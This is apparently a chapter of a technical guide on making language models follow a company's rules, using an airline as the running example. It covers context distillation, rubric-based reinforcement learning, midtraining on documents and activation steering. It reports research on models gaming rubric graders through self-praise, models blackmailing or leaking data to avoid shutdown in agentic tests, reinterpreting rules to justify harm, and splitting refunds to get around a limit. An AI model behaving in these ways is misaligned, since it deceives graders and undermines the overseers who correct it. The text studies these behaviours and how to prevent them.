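One model can learn several policies. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on four artificial policies together, using 30,000 cases, its success rate on each was within 2 percentage points of its rate after training on that policy alone. They did not try more than four policies because of the computation required.

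### Solved cases, with and without extra practice

Liu and colleagues trained two open-weight models on 1,000 to 30,000 solved cases from CC-Gen, their generator of artificial policies. CC-Gen supplied the correct actions, and the researchers wrote the reasoning.

Even a large sample of cases may seldom reach the rarer branches of a nested rule. Liu and colleagues therefore add a stage before the training on solved cases. A model sorts the policy into the four kinds of rule described earlier and writes practice material suited to each:

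- paraphrases of the rules, and questions about them with answers, fewer than 1,000 pairs in all
- examples of model behaviour, with 1,000 situations for each behavioural rule and a reply that obeys it
- simulated scenarios, 5,000 for each conditional rule, in which the model has to apply that rule to particular facts, such as working out one customer's baggage fee

The mix also includes the solved cases. During the added stage, the model learns to predict every token, including those in the questions, as in its original training. It then trains on the solved cases in the usual way.

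The table gives success rates for policies with five tasks, after training on 30,000 cases. Depth is the number of nested conditions, as before.

| Model | Depth | Policy in the prompt | Solved cases only | With the added stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4% | 59% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62% | 42% | 57% |
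| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

The method easily beat Qwen2.5-32B's prompted baseline, but that baseline was very weak, completing only 1% of tasks with the policy in the prompt. Qwen3-32B could use the policy in its prompt, and the full method scored 6 points below its prompted baseline at depth three. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

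Oddly, the model that was worse with a prompt ended up far better after training. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disrupted reasoning skills Qwen3-32B already had, and a further experiment supports this. When they replaced the reasoning they had written with reasoning generated by Qwen3-32B, its success rate at 30,000 cases rose from 36% to 46% without the added stage and from 47% to 58% with it. The 58% is above the 53% achieved with prompting. The airline should therefore have the model it is training write the reasoning, and keep only the attempts that reach the correct outcome.

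With only 1,000 solved cases at depth three, the added stage raised the success rate from 0% to 36% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 1% to 16% for Qwen3-32B. The stage reduces the need for complete solved cases but not for data overall, because a policy with five tasks and five values per task can require 125,000 simulated scenarios. If half of the airline's 200 rules are conditional, the same method would require 500,000 scenarios.

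Liu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the simulated scenarios, Qwen3-32B's success at depth three fell from 47% to 44% with 30,000 solved cases, and from 16% to 9% with 1,000. When they kept all the material but used it for ordinary fine-tuning instead of a separate stage, success fell to 42% and 8%. Both parts helped more when there were fewer solved cases.

### Applying a rule and explaining it

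A customer may ask how baggage fees work without wanting to book a bag. Liu and colleagues tested whether models could answer such questions about the policy, and a judge model scored the answers out of 100. Qwen3-32B scored 76 with the policy in its prompt. After the added stage and training on 1,000 solved cases, it scored 59, and with 30,000 cases it scored 13. Models trained on solved cases alone scored 0. Training on more solved cases made the model better at completing tasks but worse at explaining the policy.

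Putting all the practice material into the final fine-tuning largely prevented this, with a score of 61 at 30,000 cases, but that version completed 42% of tasks instead of 47%. An airline whose customers ask many questions about its rules might accept the lower completion rate, or add question-and-answer pairs to the last stage and measure both abilities. General instruction-following hardly changed under either kind of training.

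### The test on τ-bench

Liu and colleagues also tried their method on the retail part of τ-bench. They changed the test so that the customer states the whole request at the start. Qwen3-32B attempted 500 training tasks, and the 282 it solved became its training cases.

| Qwen3-32B on τ-bench retail | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 26.96% |
| Solved cases only | 23.48% |
| Full method | 28.70% |

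These percentages match 31, 27 and 33 successes out of 115 tasks, so the full method beat the prompt by two tasks in a single run. This suggests that the model did about as well without the policy text as with it, though its success rate was low in both cases.

Removing the policy shortened the input by 34.8%, and by as much as 97.3% on CC-Gen, where the policy makes up nearly all of the input. The airline's percentage will also depend on how long its conversations are.

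### Deliberative alignment

The idea of training a model to reason from rules it no longer sees comes from safety work. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models its safety specifications:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the safety rules relevant to a request in the system prompt, and have the model reason about them before it answers.
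3. Have a grader model that sees the rules filter the results, then delete the rules from the prompts.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The same grader, still with access to the rules, contributes to the scores.

Steps 2 to 4 resemble context distillation with a filter, except that the training text includes reasoning that refers to the rules. The model therefore learns the content of the rules as well as the behaviour they require. Earlier methods such as Constitutional AI used written principles only to label or rank answers, so the model had to infer the principles from the labels.

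OpenAI's o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and other 2024 models. In one example, a user encodes a request for help evading the police to disguise it. In its reasoning, the model decodes the message, recalls the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and concludes that it must refuse.

Recalling rules in the reasoning adds output tokens, which can cost more than the input tokens saved. If the airline's assistant wrote out all 12 applicable rules before each reply, it would produce 720 extra tokens each time. At an illustrative $5 per million output tokens, 100,000 replies a day would cost an extra $360, three times the price of sending the full rule set from the cache. The training cases should therefore refer to the relevant part of a rule in a few words, as the baggage case does.

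In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning in training data should come from detailed rules. They fine-tuned two open-weight models on 500 harmful requests, with reasoning based on either a long safety code or a brief principle and a few example cases. An automated attack called PAIR succeeded against Llama 3 8B 44% of the time before fine-tuning, 38% after training on the code, and 30% after training on the cases. The models trained on cases also gave more helpful answers to harmless requests. Training on refusals without reasoning stopped more attacks in three of four comparisons, but made the models refuse harmless requests indiscriminately.

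Worked cases suit safety decisions, which depend on judging a situation, and they would suit the airline's tone rule for the same reason. A model can't work out the 23 kg baggage limit from a few precedents, so for that rule the reasoning should still come from the full text.

### TriMPI and rules about images

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, extend this kind of training to policies that involve pictures. An airline might need this for a rule about photographs of damaged luggage. Their method, TriMPI, has three stages:

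1. The model trains on the policy text together with images, questions, reasoning and answers. It learns to predict everything except the images.
2. It trains on solved cases with reasoning, without the policy.
3. It practises by reinforcement learning.

In the third stage, the model writes a group of answers to each question and receives a reward $r_i$ for each. A common method, GRPO, compares every answer with the rest of its group:

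$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the group teaches the model nothing. This happens often with complicated policies, because a model without the policy rarely stumbles on the right answer.

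PolicyRollout, the new part of TriMPI, addresses this by having the model write a second group of answers with the policy in its context. Training compares both groups using the same reward, then treats every answer as if the model had written it without the policy. The table shows how each stage affects Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first two tests use six-layer decision trees about pictures of simple objects, and the second includes example images in the policy. The third has 24 rules for using 13 tools, and few training examples.

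| Method | Picture rules in text | Picture rules with images | Tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 13.2% | 5.7% | 21.5% |
| Solved cases with reasoning | 17.8% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
| Policy training, then solved cases | 22.8% | 27.1% | 65.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 55.9% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| The same, with PolicyRollout | 65.9% | 84.7% | 81.1% |
| For comparison: Claude 4 Sonnet, policy in the prompt | 90.1% | 77.8% | 56.0% |

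Reinforcement learning contributed most of the improvement on the picture rules. The small model did poorly when only prompted, as did Qwen2.5-32B, so the last row is a more demanding comparison. The trained model beat a much stronger prompted model in two of the three tests. It also needed up to 93.9% fewer prompt tokens.

In these tests, putting the policy back in the fully trained model's prompt lowered its scores to 35.2%, 69.9% and 66.8%. An operator who wants to keep the rules in the prompt as a safeguard should also include them in the prompt during training.

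In some of the remaining errors, the model cited a numbered condition that the policy didn't contain. Wang and colleagues compared how often each condition appeared in the model's reasoning and in correct reasoning. The average difference was 39.7 after training on solved cases and 38.7 after adding ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 7.1 with the full method. Reading the reasoning can therefore reveal problems even when the final answer is correct.

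Reinforcement learning seems to be better at teaching a model to use rules than at teaching it new facts. *SE-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could learn the documentation of functions with made-up names. Fine-tuning worked when the solutions were written with the documentation, which was then removed. Standard reinforcement learning on such solutions scored zero. A model that has never seen a name gives it almost no probability, and the usual limit on the size of each update keeps that probability from rising fast enough. Penalising below-average answers also reduced the score to zero. TriMPI avoids the problem by teaching the policy in its first two stages. The airline's prices and limits are arbitrary facts too, so they belong in the worked cases, before any reinforcement learning.

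### Rewarding compliance with many rules

Each picture test has one correct answer, which a program can check. A reply to an airline customer has to satisfy about 12 rules, some of which take judgement to apply. For such tasks, developers use a rubric (a list of criteria for one request) and have a grader model decide whether the reply meets each criterion.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick this way. Their rubrics for conversations governed by a system prompt average 9.8 criteria. They trained the grader on human judgements because an ordinary model graded less well, and they added criteria to catch attempts to fool the grader. The model's score on their own test rose by 6.7 points. Its instructions stayed in the prompt throughout, so this training improves rule-following in general but does not by itself remove any rules from the context window.

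The score can also give partial credit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not. The weight $w_k$ is positive for something the reply should contain and negative for something it should avoid. Suppose a baggage quote gets a weight of 6 for the correct fee, 2 for explaining it and −2 for an exclamation mark. A calm, well-explained reply with the wrong fee earns $(2+2)/10 = 0.4$. The airline may prefer to give such a reply nothing.

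### How models exploit a grader

Training reinforces whatever raises a model's score, including answers that the grader mistakenly rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models recheck the results. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly credited |
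|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The scores GPT-4o mini gave kept rising after real improvement had stopped. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, but of the same kinds. In 36% of the errors, the grader accepted a reply that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something that the reply only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The airline has already split the tone rule into four entries, which removes an opportunity for the first kind of error.

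An accurate grader can still reward bad replies if the rubric is incomplete. With gpt-oss-120b as grader, judges preferred the trained model's answer 86% of the time when they used the medical rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's answer 78% of the time without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 9% went to correctness or to things the answer should avoid. An airline rubric made only of the 12 applicable rules would have the same defect because it wouldn't penalise acting on the other 188.

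Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known weaknesses in a grader, such as a bonus for replies that contain self-praise or certain words. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the weakness in six of eight experiments, starting between training steps 68 and 478. On a test of instruction-following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training with a clean grader, and 23.7 after training with a grader that favoured self-praise. The researchers found that models discover a trick sooner when it often appears in replies that are good anyway. This overlap also makes the trick harder to notice.

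Self-praise can also raise a reply's score when nobody has tampered with the grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes replies that claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric. Regrading the suspicious ones with instructions not to reward such claims cut their average score from 0.83 to 0.42. It is safer to make the grader quote the lines that satisfy each criterion and have software check the quotations.

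Another defence is to hide a random part of each rubric at every training step, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) do in *Rubric Dropout*. They score all replies to one request on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. Hiding 30% to 50% worked best.

### A grader for the airline

As with guards, code can grade the rules on baggage fees and exclamation marks, while those on acknowledgements and jokes need a judge model. For refunds, the reward has to depend on the correct outcome, which is a full refund when the airline cancelled the flight. A model rewarded only for passing the payment guard could learn to send every claim to a human agent. Grading must also include requests to which a rule does not apply, and penalize the model for applying it anyway.

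The airline should use the strongest judge it can afford and regularly recheck a sample with a different one. If the training score rises while the second judge's score stays flat, the airline should stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a further signal that needs no judge. The model writes replies with the criteria in its prompt, and the software measures how probable those replies are with and without the criteria. Averaged over $N$ replies, the gap is

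$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_i^{\text{without}} - \ell_i^{\text{with}}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the average log-probability per token of reply $i$. A value near zero means that the text hardly changes what the model would write. In their four main experiments, the gap closely followed the scores from the three stronger models, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 training steps of them. The airline could compute the same gap with its 200 rules as the text. It would miss a rule that the model misreads in the same way with and without the text, so the baggage quotes still need checking against the program's fees.

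## Training on documents that explain the rules

Worked cases, like examples in a prompt, can be consistent with several rules. Near misses rule out only the misreadings that staff anticipate. To prevent other misreadings, the airline could train the model on documents that state the rules and explain the reasons for them, which gives the model a basis for choosing between interpretations.

A model can also generalize far too broadly from narrow examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions an experiment in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act in general as if it came from that century.

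### Following a description without examples

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model can act on a description it has seen only in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then gave the model English questions addressed to Pangolin and counted replies in German as correct.

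Fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description raised accuracy from 2% to at most 6%. Using 300 different paraphrases instead raised it to 17%. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but they improved less at acting on them.

Accuracy was lower still when a model had to combine two documents. In one version, some documents stated that the company Latent made Pangolin, and others stated that Pangolin spoke German. The question mentioned only Latent. The best model scored 9% across the seven chatbots. The airline would create the same difficulty if one document gave the €300 limit and another gave its exception. Each document should therefore include its rule's exceptions and any rules that override it.

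These models are old, and the test didn't let them reason before answering. A current model can write down the rule it remembers and then apply it, which should help. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) also describes later work in which models inferred a concept from training examples that each contained only part of the information.

Training on descriptions can also help with reinforcement learning, which can't strengthen a behaviour the model never shows. Berglund and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B for film reviews and rewarded it with up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. A model that had trained on the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, while one trained without them never discovered the larger reward. But the first model then also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other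 chatbots. If a model similarly lost the condition on the airline's exception for cancelled flights, every customer might get a full refund.

### Model spec midtraining

Language models start with pretraining, where they learn to predict an enormous amount of general text. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning. A model writes a large and varied set of documents about the rule set and the reasons behind it, and the model being trained learns to predict that text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on sample conversations that follow the rules.

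The first experiment used deliberately ambiguous conversations that expressed only tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents attributed these tastes to a preference for affordable things, and another to a preference for American things. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B each trained on one set of documents, then on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these preferences less strongly.

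The effect is less consistent in other models. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six of them. Write $T_{de}$ for how strongly a model shows the intended value, where $d$ is 1 if it trained on the documents and $e$ is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations, and both are otherwise 0. If the documents change what a model learns from the conversations, they should make a bigger difference when the conversations follow:

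$$T_{11} - T_{01} > T_{10} - T_{00} .$$

Six models and two values gave twelve comparisons. The inequality held clearly in six and marginally in one, and the other five showed no significant effect.

Li and colleagues found a much larger effect on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent acts unethically to preserve itself or protect its goals. In their test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The sample conversations were short chats without tools or a similar temptation.

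| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: misaligned | Qwen3-32B: misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

This result held up when Baines and colleagues tested the released models and measured rates of 3% and 11%. But they also found that Qwen2.5-32B's rate rose from 6% to 31% when only 2% of the conversations contradicted the rule set. That was still better than the 65% they measured without the documents. When 20% of the conversations contradicted the rule set, the rate was 67%, about as high as before any of this training, although models trained without the documents did even worse.

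Training on the documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many conversations for similar results. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many when the conversations contained no reasoning, and about a tenth as many when they did. When trained on the largest numbers of conversations with reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to reveal any remaining advantage.

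Training on documents therefore makes most sense for the airline when it has few worked cases. Writing 41 million tokens of documents would be a one-time cost of about $205 at the $5 per million output tokens assumed earlier, much less than paying staff to check thousands of cases.

### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

The airline's rule list can include the reason for each rule, and a second experiment by Li and colleagues suggests training the model on those reasons too. They wrote three versions of a set of five core rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one split each rule into many subrules, which made it about as long as the version with reasons. Both longer versions reduced misalignment compared with the rules alone.

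The researchers also measured policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful action.

| Version of the rule set | Qwen2.5-32B: policy misuse | Qwen3-32B: policy misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

An airline assistant with a €300 refund limit might get around it by paying a €500 claim as two refunds of €250. Explaining that the limit exists so that a person looks at every large payment would discourage this, as would a subrule that applies the limit to the total for a booking. The explanation might also discourage workarounds that no subrule covers.

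Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on three versions of the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said the rules applied because the model's constitution assigned them, and the third justified four of the rules by the fifth, which was to be pro-American. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the three resulting models for breaking the rules. After the models learned to answer harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, they had overlapping rates of harmful answers. They also differed little on tests of honesty and misalignment.

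Li and colleagues tested whether giving a model the reason for a rule helps it interpret the rule in a new situation, while Khursheed and colleagues tested whether it keeps the model following the rule despite training that rewards breaking it. The reasons also differed in quality. In one experiment, the model was supposed to avoid causing harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, a reason that does little to help it decide which requests are harmful.

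Explaining the reason for an exact rule can lead the model to apply the rule too broadly. If the documents explain that cancelled flights earn a full refund because the customer didn't get what they paid for, the model may decide that a nine-hour delay deserves one too. The airline should combine reasons with subrules that state the rule's limits, such as "a delay of any length is not a cancellation."

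### Anthropic's answers and documents

Anthropic reached similar conclusions after its Claude 4 models blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. This lowered the average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

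They then added instructions to the system prompt while sampling the answers, and removed them before training. The best instructions told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. Training on the resulting answers reduced misalignment to about 3%. The assistant acted acceptably in both sets of conversations, but in the second set it more often explained the ethical reasons for its choice. This is a form of context distillation that uses a few sentences about character instead of a rule set.

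A different set of conversations worked as well with much less data. In these, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. With 3 million tokens of them, the model did as well on the tests as with about 85 million tokens of conversations resembling the tests. Kutasov and colleagues produced the answers in two steps:

1. The model answers with an instruction in its system prompt to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published rule set.
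2. A new copy of the model reads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the answer to follow that section more closely.

Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%, about 19 times as high. The airline could add this step when it prepares training replies. A model with all 200 rules in its prompt would write the first draft, and a second pass would revise it with only the applicable rules in the prompt. The shorter list should make the teacher more accurate, as with the shop discounts in the distillation experiments.

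Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution. To test whether the format mattered, they turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats, although the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while chats mainly teach them how to use facts they have already learned. Training on chats full of unfamiliar claims may also teach the assistant to make things up.

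Training a model on a large set of constitution documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The training included no blackmail scenarios, and after the documents the model was trained only on general conversations. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way. To get enough variety, the researchers had Claude list document types, divide each into subtypes, write several documents per subtype and revise each one.

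The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

### Why OpenAI found no lasting effect

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported mostly negative results with a model similar to its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, and a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through training in maths, coding and general reasoning, with no safety training.

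On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. In ordinary conversations, the copy trained on good AIs and the copy trained on bad AIs behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On one test, the copy trained on bad AIs did better than the one trained on good AIs. In tasks where the model worked as an agent, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

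| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A rule set and its reasons, 41 million tokens | A constitution, plus stories, over 300 million tokens | Scenarios about AI behaviour, 340 million tokens |
| Examples afterwards | Conversations that follow the rule set | General conversations | Maths, coding and reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | None | Rewarded harmless behaviour, in a separate test | Rewarded correct solutions |
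| Main tests | Agents facing replacement | Blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime | Quizzes, conversations and agent tasks |

One likely explanation is that OpenAI's documents described how AIs acted in particular situations but did not teach a rule set. Fiction itself isn't the problem, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced misalignment by training on 14 million tokens of stories written to follow the constitution.

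The training that followed probably matters as well. Li and colleagues found that training on documents alone worked far less well than training on documents and matching conversations, and OpenAI's models had no such conversations. Reinforcement learning can also weaken what a model learned from documents. Baines and colleagues tested models on choices between following a charter and minimising cost. After reinforcement learning on cases where both led to the same choice, a model that had trained on charter documents followed the charter only 8 percentage points more often than one that hadn't. In a version that let the model reason first, it often wrote about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest option anyway.

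Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On OpenAI's blackmail test, both sets of documents helped substantially, and those about well-behaved AIs helped more, which fits Anthropic's results. Nobody has varied the documents, the later training and the tests one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. OpenAI suggests trying documents about a model's specification, and acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

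### Hundreds of exact conditions

A model can pass most of these tests with a general sense of how to behave, but to apply the airline's baggage rule, it needs to know that the limit is 23 kg and that the fee for heavier bags is €40.

The charter experiment by Baines and colleagues comes closer to this. The model assigns crews to trading voyages under an invented charter with seven clauses that can decide the choice. One clause requires a crew to have completed fewer than three voyages that week. Another says that if two crews are tied on the earlier criteria, the one with more deferrals that quarter goes first. The documents covered all seven clauses, but the worked examples that followed never depended on these two.

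Models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, whether or not they had trained on the documents. For the other two clauses, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Even 53% compliance is far too low for a rule about payments.

About half of the documents worked through a specific case. In a test with Gemma 3 12B, the full set raised the share of choices that followed the charter from 22% to 65%, whereas documents that only described the clauses raised it to 37%. The airline's documents should therefore include cases such as a gold member with a 26 kg bag.

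A second experiment used "Python 4", an invented version of Python with arbitrary rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons or writing large numbers with underscores. The researchers tested eight rules that the documents covered, and 1,024 training examples demonstrated four of them. The table shows how often models applied the rules before and after training on the examples.

| Model | Demonstrated rules: before | Demonstrated rules: after | Other rules: before | Other rules: after |
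|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 83% | 48% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 88% | 60% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% | 91% | 75% | 50% |

Before training on examples, the documents produced encouraging results. Without them, the models almost never applied the four undemonstrated rules, so documents can teach exact and arbitrary requirements. But training on examples of some rules made the models apply the others less. If the airline writes worked cases for its 50 most common rules and leaves the other 150 to the documents, fine-tuning may make the model apply those 150 less often.

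A few mistakes in the examples can also change which policy a model follows. In another charter test, nearly all the examples fitted both the charter and a policy of choosing the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of the test cases where the two policies differed. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, that share fell to 13%. The model could still recite the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit. The 164 examples probably had so much influence because they were the only ones that showed which policy to choose. If the refund limit conflicts with generosity to a customer in only a few of the airline's cases, staff should check every one.

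Reminding the model of its training does not seem to fix this. Baines and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to act as an AI dispatcher or to follow the charter, without listing the clauses. Neither reminder made a significant difference, while putting the full charter in the prompt did. A short policy identifier may therefore not be enough to make a model apply rules it knows only from documents.

The amount of text is another obstacle. The largest Python 4 set used about 50 million tokens to cover 19 language features and background facts, or 2.6 million for each. At that rate, the airline's 200 rules would require about 520 million tokens. A first draft would cost around $2,600, about the same as sending the full rule set from the cache for three weeks. The airline would also have to check the documents, because a wrong threshold would teach the model the wrong rule. For the charter, an automatic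 judge and other checks rejected about a fifth of the documents in the main set.

The method also requires more control over training than an ordinary fine-tuning service offers. Baines and colleagues trained base models on the documents before teaching them to hold conversations. They also tried adding the weight changes learned from the documents to a finished Gemma 4 31B. At first, this model could not solve any Python 4 problems. After training on examples and with reinforcement learning, it applied the demonstrated rules more than 70% of the time and the other rules about 20% of the time.

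The airline's tone rule is the best candidate for this kind of training because it applies to more situations than anyone can list. Documents can also explain that upset customers want to know someone has understood their problem, which helps a model decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Documents explaining why the refund limit overrides goodwill could also help, but the model would still need worked cases to learn the limit's amounts and exceptions. For the baggage rule, the airline should focus on cases that cover every branch.

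## Steering the model when a condition is detected

The airline's tone rule is a good candidate for activation steering because it governs how a reply is worded. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the operator's software can turn it on for one reply and off for the next.

### Adding a vector

In the simplest version, the software adds a vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at one or more of the model's layers:

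$$h' = h + \alpha v ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To find $v$ for the tone rule, the airline would collect pairs of replies to the same messages, one sober and one jokey. It would run the model on both kinds, record the activations, and subtract the jokey average from the sober one.

The steering strength needs tuning because a push that is too weak has no effect, and one that is too strong makes the text less fluent and can lead the model to refuse harmless requests, as *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) points out. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier research in which a steering vector worked on some inputs but had a weaker or opposite effect on others.

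Steering needs access to the model's weights because the software has to alter the activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost always puts the model in an internal state that no prompt can produce exactly.

### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector that steers every reply is little use for a rule that applies only under some condition. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second vector, used to detect when to steer. The method, CAST, has four steps, shown here for the rule "if a request is harmful, refuse".

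1. Collect contrasting examples. For the refusal vector, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings such as "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me", which gave 10,000 pairs. For the condition vector, they paired 4,050 harmful requests with harmless ones.
2. Run the model on the examples and record the activations at each layer. Average them over the opening words for the refusal vector, and over the whole request for the condition vector.
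3. At each layer, subtract the overall average and find the direction along which the examples vary most, called the first principal component. This direction is the vector.
4. Search for the layer and threshold at which the condition vector best separates harmful from harmless requests. Choose the strength of the refusal vector by hand.

When a request comes in, the software compares the activations $h$ with their projection onto the condition vector $c$, which is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$:

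$$h' = h + f\,\alpha v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\, c .$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, the measure used earlier to search for rules, and $\theta$ is the threshold. In practice, the researchers also apply tanh to the projection. The software can be set to steer when the similarity is either above or below the threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, checking at layer 7 worked best, and the software steered when the similarity was below 0.048. The software checks once, while the model processes the request, and if the condition is met, it adds the refusal vector at every token of the reply.

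| Hermes 2 Pro | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| Refusal vector always on | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| Refusal vector only when the condition holds | 83.3% | 2.4% |

With the condition, six other models refused 70% to 91% of harmful requests and 1.8% to 6.8% of harmless ones.

The table also gives a rough idea of the detector's accuracy. Adding the condition reduced refusals of harmful requests by about 15 points, so the detector must have missed at least about 15% of those requests. On harmless requests, the permanent vector raised the refusal rate by 90.8 points and the conditional one raised it by 1.4, so the condition fired wrongly on about 1.5% of them. Across all seven models, this estimate ranges from 0.3% to 7%. The test was fairly easy because the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries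 that use the euro, rather than requests that resembled harmful ones.

### Joining conditions with "or" and "not"

The software joins conditions with "or" by steering if any of several similarities passes its threshold. The tone rule, for example, applies to delays, cancellations and lost property, so three condition vectors could trigger the same behaviour vector. For "not", the software reverses the comparison, so it steers on exactly the requests it would otherwise have left alone.

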